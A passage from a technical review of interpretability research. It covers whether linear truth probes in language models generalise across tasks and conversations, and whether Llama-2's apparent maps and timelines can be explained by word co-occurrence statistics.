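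Training a probe on six datasets did not make it transfer reliably to the seventh, and neither did using a more complex probe made of 16 small networks. No weighted sum of the other six directions matched a probe trained on the seventh dataset itself. Stricter thresholds were meant to keep the share of wrong answers accepted on a new task to at most 30%. An uncorrected probe accepted 34% on average. The strictest method cut this to 9% but recognised only 24% of the correct answers.

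The word "orthogonal" in the title is too strong for these numbers, since even a cosine similarity of 0.3 is far above what you would expect from random vectors with thousands of dimensions.

Directions from logistic regression can also differ even if the underlying truth direction is the same. In the earlier example of two datasets with the same mean difference but opposite diagonal stretches, the best classifiers are (10.9, -9.1) and (10.9, 9.1). The cosine similarity of those two vectors is

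$$\frac{10.9^2 - 9.1^2}{10.9^2 + 9.1^2} \approx 0.18$$

Low similarity between such probes therefore doesn't show that truth has a different direction in each task. Comparing mean differences would be a better test. The failed transfer is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to detect errors with a probe.

### Typos and unusual word order

A probe can fail on new data because it learned the wrong direction or because the model no longer separates true from false statements in that data. To isolate the second possibility, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, retrained their probes after every change to the text. They added typos and stray punctuation, inserted negations, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged them to follow the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They tested ten models from four families.

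For each altered dataset, they also measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts the words poorly. In Llama 3.1 8B, true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection were almost perfectly separable at first, with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Separability fell as perplexity rose, with a standardised slope of -0.43 for the linear probe and -0.64 for asking the model directly. The slope was much steeper, at -1.76, for a nonlinear probe on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 were no more robust and possibly less so.

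Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and depends on resemblance to the training text. They retrained each probe, so a badly chosen direction can't explain the decline. But a model may fail to interpret a sentence full of typos, and then it can't judge the claim even if it has learned the fact. The steeper decline in the model's own answers fits this explanation. They found the same decline for exam questions that the model answers correctly, which rules out missing knowledge but doesn't show that the model could still interpret the altered versions. The experiment therefore shows limits on where a truth probe can work, but not that the direction itself depends on surface features. Showing that would require testing whether the direction from clean text still separates true from false statements in the altered text, to the extent that they remain separable.

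### Facts that flip during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, kept the probe fixed and changed what came before the question. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", followed by each possible answer. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to predict whether the answer was factual. For a set of questions $q_i$ with factual answers $a_i^+$ and false answers $a_i^-$, they report the margin

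$$\sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score before it is converted into a probability. A negative margin means that the probe rates the false answers as more factual.

In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. The probe's margin on basic science questions became negative. The probe had apparently learned which answer was appropriate in the conversation, normally the factual one. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data and got a direction that stayed stable under such prompts.

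Even this direction reversed in longer conversations. Researchers replayed a published dialogue about whether a chatbot is conscious, and another in which a chatbot praises the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin became negative on questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same on general questions. Gemma had not written either dialogue, but a live version of the first gave similar results. When two characters argued about their own consciousness, the representation shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A story explicitly framed as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

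At the same point in the conversation, the same probe still classified general questions about basic science correctly, so the direction had not lost its meaning. But the model now placed claims about consciousness or chakras differently along it. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a role that the conversation calls for. The result fits either a direction for "true according to the current speaker" or a direction for truth in a model that the conversation had persuaded. Both are equally troublesome for someone monitoring the model, since the probe can classify a claim as factual because of what was said ten messages earlier. Lampinen and colleagues also report that steering along a direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

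### Why training produces a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation of how the direction forms that makes this dependence on context less surprising. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that detects a false statement can predict the next claim better by relying less on the facts it has memorised.

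The experiments use sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. A model can predict the second attribute better if it detects whether the first is true. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 90% of sequences are true and the rest have random attributes drawn from 100 options. A model that doesn't use the first pair has to give each random second attribute a probability of about 0.1/100, for a loss of 6.9. A model that detects that the first pair is false can give it a probability of 1/100, for a loss of 4.6. This lowers the loss by 2.3 on each false sequence, or 0.23 averaged over all sequences. If 99.9% of sequences are true, the average reduction from the false ones is about 0.007.

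The models first memorise the facts and then learn to separate true from false along a line. A higher share of true sequences delays this second phase, but it still occurs when 99.9% of sequences are true. A truth direction fails to form only when every sequence is true.

A single-layer transformer is enough to produce a linear separation between true and false statements, which appears only after the normalisation step rescales each activation to a fixed length. To see how rescaling can create a linear feature, suppose every activation has a component of 1 along some direction. The remaining components vary, but their combined length is 1 for true statements and 3 for false ones. Before rescaling, a probe along the constant direction cannot separate the two groups. Dividing each activation by its length changes the constant component to $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ for true statements and $1/\sqrt{10}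 \approx 0.32$ for false ones.

On this account, the feature indicates what kind of text the model is reading and whether the model's stored facts will help predict the rest. Those facts help less in a conversation where a chatbot calls itself a god. The evidence comes from small models and artificial data, so the mechanism in Llama-2 could be different.

### A shared direction or a sum of several

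Ying and colleagues found evidence for both general and specific truth directions in Llama-3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth transferred well to the other four, but to only some existing tests of honesty. A probe trained on all the data did well on every type and test. They also found that the training that turns models into chatbots made the models' representations of lies told to please the user less like those of other falsehoods, and that probes transferred less well between the two afterwards.

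The success of the jointly trained probe is weaker evidence for a shared truth direction than it seems. Suppose that five types of truth had five perpendicular directions $t_1, \dots, t_5$ of length 1. The sum $w = t_1 + \dots + t_5$ would still classify all five types, because $w \cdot t_i = 1$ for each. Since $w$ has length $\sqrt{5}$, the signal-to-noise ratio for each type would be about 45% of what a dedicated probe gets, but that can be enough when true and false statements are far apart. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. A better test is therefore whether a probe transfers to a type of truth left out of its training.

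Steering experiments also point to several directions. Yu and colleagues describe theirs as a cone, the set of all vectors $\lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_k v_k$ with weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$. Every direction in the cone is supposed to push the answer the same way, whereas in the plane described by Bürger and colleagues, $t_P$ reverses for negated statements. The two findings are compatible, because many directions can influence a yes-or-no answer even if only two of them account for most of the difference between true and false statements.

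Part of the disagreement comes from the use of one word for several properties, and from reading them at different places.

| Study | What the probe predicts | Where it reads the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Whether a simple statement is true | Final period, mostly middle layers |
| Bürger and colleagues | The same, including negations | Final token, one middle layer |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether a supplied answer, summary or ending is correct | Last token, selected attention heads |
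| Azizian and colleagues | Whether the model's own answer is correct | End of the answer, mainly the last layer |
| Haller and colleagues | Whether a reworded statement or answer is true | Final token, best layer |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Whether "Yes" or "No" is the factual answer | The answer word, after a conversation |

The most important difference is probably between a statement's truth and the correctness of a model's own answer. If a model confidently gives the wrong year for a battle, a probe that perfectly detects the model's beliefs should label the answer true, but Azizian and colleagues would count that label as an error. Their probes have to detect signs that the model is likely to be wrong, and those signs may well differ between recalling a name and solving a word problem. Marks and Tegmark avoided cases where a model is confidently wrong by choosing statements the models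 could be expected to know.

The choice of token also matters for a probe. In the experiments on how truth directions form, models with more than one layer didn't always encode truth at the same token. In some training runs, the model encoded it at the first attribute and copied it to the next subject, while in others the model encoded it only at the subject. A probe at a fixed token could therefore succeed on one model and fail on another that has learned the same thing.

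Definitions can't explain everything, because Azizian and colleagues used the same model, layer, token and marking method for all seven datasets and still found no shared probe for quizzes and mathematics. But in Llama-2, probes trained on comparisons between numbers transferred well to Spanish translations. So a mathematical subject doesn't prevent a shared direction when the model only has to judge a finished statement. Word problems are much harder than comparing two numbers, so difficulty could also explain the contrast.

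## How much of the map and timeline word co-occurrence already contains

Garg's tests measure what a classifier can infer from the wording of the input alone. A language model has also learned from its training text which words tend to appear together, and word vectors built from such patterns gave rough maps long before Llama-2. Two papers from 2026 examine how much these patterns reveal about places and dates. One derives the shape such vectors should take, and the other repeats the original probing experiments with word vectors in place of Llama-2.

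### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts of how often two words occur near each other mostly reflect how common the words are, so researchers compare them with what chance would produce. Let $P_i$ be the share of the text that word $i$ makes up, and let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of $i$ and $j$. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words is

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

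If two words each make up one word in 1,000, they would account for one pair in a million by chance. If they actually account for 1.5 pairs in a million, their PMI is log 1.5, or 0.41. Unrelated words have a PMI of zero, and words that occur together less often than chance predicts have a negative PMI.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier result about Word2Vec and similar algorithms. Training such an algorithm is approximately the same as looking for vectors $w_i$ whose dot products match a table of numbers close to the PMI:

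$$w_i \cdot w_j \approx M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

In the example, $M_{ij}$ is 0.40. The vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so they can't match every entry. They keep the strongest patterns in the table, which are its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector assigns each word a number so that multiplying the list of numbers by $M$ scales them all by the same factor $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. Each word's coordinate along that pattern is its number times $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

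### Months on a circle

Karkada and colleagues assume that within a family of words, such as the months, co-occurrence depends only on how far apart two words are:

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, \tilde C\big(\text{dist}(x_i, x_j)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the word's position in the year, on a timeline or on a map. For the months, this means January and April have the same PMI as September and December, because both pairs are three months apart. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry.

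Four seasons are enough to show why a circle results. Suppose that $M$ is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and -0.6 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.6 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two strongest patterns are (1, 0, -1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, -1), both with an eigenvalue of 1.6. After scaling, the first two coordinates are (0.89, 0) for winter, (0, 0.89) for spring, (-0.89, 0) for summer and (0, -0.89) for autumn. The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the table contains only how often each pair occurs together. A weaker pattern, (1, -1, 1, -1), raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers had already found this saddle shape in language models and named it after Pringles crisps.

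The same happens with 12 months. For any table that depends only on the gap between months, waves that fit a whole number of times into the year are eigenvectors:

$$\sum_j C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12}$$

The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, so the patterns come in pairs, and each pair places the months on a circle. If the PMI falls steadily as the gap between months grows, the wave with one cycle per year is the strongest, which is why a plot of the first two components shows the months in calendar order.

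To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues computed vectors for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, a text of 2.7 billion words. The months formed the predicted circle, except for May, because "may" is usually a verb. The months also formed a circle inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Gemma misplaced May too when given only the month's name, but the distortion faded when the prompt began "The month of the year is".

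### Years on an open curve

A timeline has two ends, so the waves no longer have to fit a whole number of times. Karkada and colleagues found that the PMI of two years, written as numbers such as "1776", falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between them. Rescale the years 1700 to 2020 to positions $x$ from -1 to 1, and let $\sigma$ set how quickly the PMI falls. The components are then waves of increasing frequency $k_n$ with amplitudes

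$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k_n^2}}$$

so the slowest waves are the largest. The first component is $\sin(k_1 x)$, where $k_1$ is the smallest positive solution of $\tan k = -\sigma k$. It runs from negative values for the early years to positive values for the late ones. The second is a cosine, with similar values at both ends. Plotted against each other, the two give a horseshoe with 1700 at one tip and 2020 at the other.

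This is why a linear probe works. With $\sigma = 1$, for example, $k_1$ is about 2.03, and the first component alone predicts the year with an R² of 0.95. Its errors are mainly near the ends, where the wave starts to turn back. A linear probe is a weighted sum of components, so it can add faster waves to correct these errors. For components of a repeating quantity, Karkada and colleagues prove that the best probe's squared error shrinks at least as fast as $1/m$ on a line and $1/\sqrt{m}$ on a map, where $m$ is the number of components. Halving the squared error on a map can therefore take four times as many components.

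Gurnee and Tegmark found that their probes on Llama-2 also needed few principal components to put places in order and many more to give accurate coordinates. They took this as a sign that the model has coordinates of its own. But the same result would follow if the model encodes position as waves, with slow waves giving the order and fast ones adding precision, and it would also follow for word vectors that nobody would say contain a map.

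The evidence is weaker for maps than for months and years. Karkada and colleagues compared only the 48 contiguous US states, which don't form a regular grid, so no simple formula gives the waves. They computed the waves for a model in which co-occurrence falls with distance, choosing the model's two parameters by eye, and compared maps of the strongest patterns. Word vectors, a text embedding model and Gemma all had patterns that vary slowly across the country. They left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which separated states with two-token names from the others. Even for years, the symmetry is only approximate, and the curve has kinks at the two World Wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them.

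### Removing the pairs of months

If the circle came directly from how often months appear together, removing that information should destroy it. The abstract describes the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but Karkada and colleagues left the text unchanged and edited the co-occurrence table. They set $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$ for every pair of months, as if the months occurred independently, then computed vectors with only 1,000 dimensions for the 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors nearly matched the original entries.

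The information had survived in other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose that each word $h$ has a peak season $t_h$ (as an angle), and that its PMI with month $i$ is proportional to $\cos(t_i - t_h)$. For $H$ such words spread evenly through the year, two months' rows in the table have the dot product

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \cos(t_i - t_h)\cos(t_j - t_h) = \frac{H}{2}\cos(t_i - t_j)$$

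which again depends only on the gap between the months. With just ten seasonal words and the 12 months, Karkada and colleagues could recover the order of the months. With the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, they could not.

They explain this by treating the time of year as a hidden variable that affects many words at once. If word $i$ is most common at season $t_i$, its probability at season $t$ is

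$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

where $g$ is largest at zero. Averaging over the year gives a PMI that depends only on the difference between two words' seasons, so the symmetry no longer has to be assumed separately. If $g$ is a cosine with height 0.8, for example, two words with the same peak season occur together 1.32 times as often as chance predicts, and two words from opposite seasons 0.68 times as often. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow with the number of seasonal words, while the months account for only 144 entries in the table. Changing those entries barely affects the strongest patterns.

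Editing the table is a milder test than deleting sentences, because "December" keeps all its pairings with "ski", including those from sentences that also mention January. But it suits the claim about indirect evidence. Places presumably work similarly. Two Polish towns that never appear in the same article would still get similar vectors if both occur near "Warsaw", "voivodeship" and "złoty".

### A map of the sky in four books

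Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other symmetries, including rotations of a sphere. They first reproduced the circle of months on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. The average PMI for each gap between months predicted the PMI of individual pairs with an R² of 0.87, so the symmetry holds well there.

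The next test used a sky map of 188 stars and constellations that Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found inside language models earlier in 2026. For a sphere, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves. Five of the seven models had them in the predicted order. In Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, the positions matched the real sky with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 after shuffling the names.

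Word counts from four astronomy books, totaling only 131,000 tokens, gave a score of 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. The Wikipedia sample is 130 times as long but had no detectable map of the sky, because most of its uses of these names have nothing to do with astronomy. In simulations, matching the large model's accuracy took 32 to 64 times as much text like that in the four books.

However, Storan and colleagues chose the four books from 24 because their word counts correlated with true positions in the sky. They used a 5% significance threshold, so about one of the 24 would pass by chance. This selection favours the spherical pattern but doesn't guarantee it. Storan and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorems apply to word vectors, and that extending them to a language model's activations rests on observed similarity. That similarity is limited evidence about the cause,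 because a model that learned star positions in some other way and stored them smoothly could also end up with spherical harmonics.

### Word vectors on the Llama-2 datasets

Barenholtz tested how well word vectors could reproduce the original result, using the same places and historical figures and the same split between training and test names. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name, taken from one of three standard collections (GloVe, Word2Vec or fastText), and fitted ridge probes as Gurnee and Tegmark had done. R² on the test names was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. He also refitted the probes for Llama-2 7B and got almost exactly the published scores.

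Most of Llama-2's advantage over GloVe comes from what its layers do with the tokens in a name. Averaging Llama-2's input vectors over all the tokens of a name scored only about as well as GloVe, so combining several tokens instead of using a single word vector explains little of the gap.

Part of that work is working out who or what a name refers to. An average of the vectors for "Newark" and "Airport" mixes information about every Newark in the corpus. Barenholtz also tried vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia entry, so two places with the same name don't share one. The table compares all of these on the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have an entity vector.

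| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entities | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
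| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For year of death, the difference in R² between the entity vectors and Llama-2 is within the margin of error. For places, Llama-2 is clearly better, with a median error less than a third of the entity vectors'. Pythia's errors are typically half those of the entity vectors even though its R² is about the same, so R² alone understates the gap between the entity vectors and a language model. R² squares the errors, so a few places predicted to be on the wrong continent can offset many accurate predictions.

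The comparison also favors the entity vectors. Each one already represents an identified place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to work out which one a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the list of places. Barenholtz calls them an existence proof. They show that fixed associations can support this level of accuracy once it is clear which place or person a name means.

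To find out what a probe could be using, he looked for words whose GloVe vectors are more similar to the names of places farther east, west, north or south. The names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", presumably because people in Asia, Africa and Australia mostly write British English. Those of western places were closer to "UCLA" and "Purdue", and those of southern places to "dengue". A single word's similarity to the place names had a correlation of up to 0.45 with latitude or longitude.

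### A predictor that knows only the country

The original papers left open whether Llama-2 stores positions or only labels such as "is in France", which a probe could convert into coordinates. To calculate how well perfect labels would do, Barenholtz used an oracle that is given each place's correct country and always predicts the average position of that country's places in the training data. It scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude.

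Countries are small compared with the distances between them, so about 96% of the variance in coordinates lies between countries. A probe that identified only the country, but always correctly, could therefore reach an R² of about 0.96, higher than any model in the original study. The best published scores for Llama-2, both from the 70B model, are 0.911 with a linear probe and 0.926 with a nonlinear one. An overall R² on this dataset cannot provide evidence of a map finer than a list of countries.

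Barenholtz tested whether the places a probe put farther north or east within a country were actually farther north or east. The correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude with Llama-2, 0.20 and 0.12 with Pythia, and close to zero with GloVe. He also replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, which removes all order within countries. This raised Llama-2's R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. But it also corrects predictions that fell in the wrong country, so the increase doesn't show that the order within countries was uninformative.

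For historical figures, the corresponding oracle is given only the century and scores 1.00 after rounding, because the dates span such a wide range. Dates spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 29 years, compared with more than 400 for the whole dataset, so centuries account for over 99% of the variance. No representation ordered people from the same century with a correlation above 0.14. Llama-2's typical error of 84 to 95 years is too large for that.

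Barenholtz didn't test the dataset of songs, films and books, which complicates this conclusion. Those works all came out between 1950 and 2020, so identifying the century would barely help a probe date them. Yet the original probes scored at least as high on them as on the historical figures, with little help from the spelling of the titles. Llama-2's activations evidently contain much more precise dates for recent works than for people across three millennia. How well entity vectors would do on the same works is unknown, but they might do well, since a film's vector would reflect its cast and the technology of its decade.

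### Order within countries

The weak correlations within countries could mean that Llama-2 has little information about where places are inside a country, or that the probe doesn't capture it. The probe is fitted to minimise the total squared error, and such information would reduce that error only slightly, because 96% of the variance lies between countries.

Barenholtz separated these possibilities by removing from the activations everything that a linear function of the country could predict. A new probe fitted to what remained had an overall R² of at most 0.01, as expected, but it did considerably better within countries than the original probe. He then also removed what GloVe vectors could predict beyond the country. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true positions within countries.

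| Model and coordinate | Original activations | Country removed | Country and GloVe removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, latitude | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2 7B, longitude | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Pythia 2.8B, latitude | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Pythia 2.8B, longitude | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

A probe still finds order within countries after country labels are removed, which is the study's best evidence that Llama-2 has more than those labels. The correlation of 0.55 corresponds to about 30% of the variance within countries, which is far from precise but well above zero. Removing the part that GloVe can predict lowered the correlation but left most of it. Removing random directions that account for the same amount of variance made almost no difference, so GloVe shares some of the order within countries.

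Labels for smaller regions could still explain the result. Modell found that functions resembling individual US states are easy to read from the same model, and a probe could convert those into positions as it can with countries. About a quarter of the names in the dataset also mention a state or province. Removing the GloVe component should take out much of what such words contribute, since the average for "Iowa's Dallas County" includes "Iowa". But the removal is linear, and a language model could have combined the words in ways that a linear function of their average doesn't capture. Ruling out regional labels would require removing states and provinces as well and testing whether towns within a single state are still in order.

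### Leaving out a continent

Gurnee and Tegmark had left one country at a time out of the probe's training data and found that the probe usually still placed that country in the right direction from the centre. Barenholtz left out whole continents, and the probes failed with every representation. For Llama-2, R² fell from 0.89 for both latitude and longitude with a random split to -0.22 for latitude and -0.64 for longitude, which is worse than predicting the average position for every place. When the Americas were left out, the median error in longitude was 152 degrees.

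He treats this as evidence that none of these representations generalises as a map should. But the test is very demanding, because a probe fitted without the Americas has almost no training data between 30°W and 170°W and has to extrapolate far beyond the longitudes it was fitted on. When only a single country is left out, the training data usually include neighbouring countries on several sides.

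A smooth and complete map could fail this test too. On the timeline from 1700 to 2020, the single wave $\sin(2.03x)$ from before recovers the year well when a probe is fit on the whole range. The wave is nearly straight from 1780 to 1940, so a probe fit only on those years learns that slope. But the wave flattens and turns back after 1940, so the probe dates 1980 to about 1947 and 2020 to about 1938, in the wrong order. The representation contains every year, but the probe fails because it fits a straight line to part of a curve. If Llama-2 encodes the world in waves, as Karkada and colleagues propose, a linear probe should do badly on a continent left out of its training data, whether or not the model has a good map.

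The failure therefore doesn't count much against a map, but it does remove one possible argument for a map, because Llama-2, like the word vectors, failed to extrapolate. For historical figures, Barenholtz left out each of five periods in turn. Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero. Three of the five periods have training data on both sides, so the language models seem somewhat better than static vectors at filling gaps in time.

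### Co-occurrence as a rival or a route

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their probes as evidence for representations that reflect the real world and against "superficial statistics". Barenholtz's results weaken that inference, because fixed word associations can produce much of the same accuracy. He doesn't claim that language models lack world models, only that decoding accuracy on new names can't distinguish a world model from associations. He tested no model larger than 7B and didn't study interventions, and he notes that averaging word vectors probably understates what associations can do. He suggests that future studies report word vectors as a baseline and describe how large a model's advantage over them is and whether the model only sorts items into groups more accurately or has a different sort of structure.

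IAI's *LLMs show language does not describe reality* reports his broader argument that language can't depend on contact with the world, because language models speak coherently without any. On that view, relations between words are enough to explain a map recovered from text, without supposing that the model represents the Earth.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, draw the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. To get a direction for time, they subtract the vectors of early texts, such as State of the Union speeches from the late 1980s, from those of late ones. They then rank other texts along this direction. The order is roughly chronological, which they regard as another sign that models develop grounded representations of the world. But political vocabulary changes from decade to decade, so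 a ranking by vocabulary alone could also be roughly chronological, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

Karkada and colleagues give a reason to think these readings may be compatible. Co-occurrence depends on distance because the world affects what people write. Snow falls in January and February, so both months appear near "ski". Neighbouring towns share a river, a dialect and a football league, so their names appear near the same words. Compressing the co-occurrence counts into a few dimensions then recovers the variable that produced them, such as the time of year or a location. They describe the result as "a form of perceptual grounding". They also cite earlier work which found that language models learn simple correlations between words before more complex ones. If so, a model could start with a rough map from co-occurrence and refine it later in training.

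On this account, a world model can come from co-occurrence, but co-occurrence can mislead because people don't mention places together in proportion to how close they are. Réunion is an island in the Indian Ocean, more than 9,000 km from Paris, but it is part of France and shares French institutions, politicians and newspapers. A representation built only from associations should place it too close to Europe. If Llama-2 places such territories correctly while entity vectors place them too close to the governing country, Llama-2 has learned something that the associations don't contain. Barenholtz recommends tests of this kind, with items whose location or date differs from what their names and neighbours would suggest.

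Text also contains information that co-occurrence counts discard, such as word order. "Lyon is south of Paris" and "Paris is south of Lyon" add the same pairs to a co-occurrence table, but a transformer can distinguish them. Statements like these could help explain why Llama-2's positions are three times as accurate as those of the entity vectors, although better use of plain associations might also explain it. Neither study separates these explanations.

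Knowing where a representation comes from also doesn't tell us what a model does with it. Karkada and colleagues' theory explains the circles of weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B in the same way, by how often the names of days appear together. But Engels and colleagues found that, of the two models, only Mistral could use its circle to count days.
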